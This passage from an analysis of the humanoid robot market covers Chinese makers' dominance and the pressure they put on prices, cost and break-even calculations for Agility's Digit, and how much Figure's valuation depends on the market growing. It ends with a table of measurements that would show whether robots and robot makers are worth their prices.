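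Chinese companies made more than 95% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, according to IDC and figures reported in TechNode. By Counterpoint's count, AgiBot shipped about 9,700 and Unitree more than 7,000, together about three quarters of the market. Unitree's average price is about $25,000, an eighth of Digit's purchase price. The company introduced a small model for $5,900 in July 2025.

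Most of these robots don't compete directly with Digit yet. Unitree's best-selling humanoid is small and popular with universities, while Digit lifts about 16 kilograms and its successor should lift 23. But Chinese makers are moving into factories as well. UBTech, whose customers include carmakers, raised its 2026 shipment target for its industrial Walker S robots to 5,000, up from an earlier range of 2,000 to 3,000.

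In November 2025, China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, warned of a bubble. It said that over half of the country's more than 150 humanoid makers were start-ups or newcomers from other industries, and it worried that very similar products would flood the market and leave less room for research. Analysts have since said that factories can build more humanoids than customers want, according to PureSource News. The outlet also reports that state-owned companies placed most of the orders in 2025.

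By contrast, China's industry ministry and the agency that supervises state-owned companies want the country to be able to deploy humanoids on a scale of 10,000 by the end of 2026, according to Nexithon Technologies. Such government support can keep weak makers in business and prices low for longer than customer demand alone would.

Low prices help customers because a cheap robot can be slow and still pay for itself. A $25,000 robot that lasts five years and costs $15,000 a year to service, the same as Digit, would cost about $1,670 a month. If it worked at half human speed and replaced labor costing $30 an hour, it would break even after 111 hours a month, compared with 567 for a rented Digit.

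Companies that sell only robot software can also gain when rob prices fall. Suppose a working robot saves a warehouse $60,000 a year. If the machine costs $40,000 a year, the warehouse will pay at most $20,000 for the software. If competition pushes the machine's cost down to $10,000, the software could sell for up to $50,000, while the robot maker's income per machine falls by three quarters.

The software company can keep that gain only if it has few competitors. AgiBot and Galbot, two of the largest Chinese makers, train their own models, and Nvidia gives one away. If good software becomes cheap too, most of the saving goes to the warehouse and its customers.

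Robot makers with high costs would suffer most. If competition forced Digit's rent down to $30,000 a year, Agility would collect $175,000 per robot over five years, including the deployment fee, and spend $240,000, a loss of $65,000. To break even, it would need a rent of about $43,000 a year or much cheaper parts. Agility expects its manufacturing costs to fall, and American customers may pay more for a supplier that isn't Chinese.

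In *Humanoid Robots 2026* (2026), the consultancy Roland Berger expects advanced humanoids to fall in price to $20,000 to $30,000 and to work for about $2 an hour. Such low prices would be good for customers but would limit makers' revenue, even though investors often cite these forecasts as good news. If makers could charge only $2 an hour, a robot that worked 4,000 hours a year would bring in $8,000. Figure would then need almost six million robots, instead of 456,000, to reach the $46 billion of yearly revenue calculated earlier.

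Agility's plans are far smaller than either number. According to Crowe, its filing projects about 800 Digit 5 robots in 2027, 7,000 by 2030 and up to 25,000 by 2035. Figure's price seems to require at least 100,000 humanoids that customers pay for by 2033. Figure may grow faster than Agility, but an investor who buys in at a $39 billion valuation is counting on a market several times larger than the one Agility has described to its shareholders.

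### Measurements that would settle the question

*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) argues that, besides average success rates, developers should record how often people step in, how often the robot recovers from its own mistakes and how much energy it uses. Most of these measures affect the customer's full cost for each completed task, which average success rates alone can't show.

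Suppose a robot costs $8,917 a month, including its share of the deployment fee, and needs 20 hours of help at $30 an hour. If it works 400 hours a month and moves 150 totes an hour, each tote costs about 16 cents. A worker who earns $30 an hour and moves 200 totes an hour costs 15 cents per tote. The robot would match that cost at about 160 totes an hour.

| Measurement | Result that would support today's prices |
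|---|---|
| Cost per completed task, including failures and human help | lower than a worker's at the same station |
| Paid hours per robot per month | at least 300 for Digit, at human speed and $30 an hour |
| Time to reach full speed at a new site | days or weeks, without recording new data each time |
| Renewals by customers with no stake in the maker | most renew at full price and rent more robots |
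| Maker's gross margin, including repairs | stays high as Chinese competition pushes rents down |
| Robots in paid work | tens of thousands by about 2030, not counting entertainment and data collection |

The first four rows would show whether robots are worth buying, and the last two would show whether their makers are worth investing in. Investors could lose money on the fifth row even if customers get everything in the first four.

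Some of these numbers should appear soon. Agility now has to publish regular accounts. Its first Digit 5 deliveries are due in 2027, as are GXO's trials of Apollo. If GXO is paying full rent for hundreds of humanoids by the end of 2028, that would be strong evidence for the investors' case, because GXO can choose among five makers or hire people instead.
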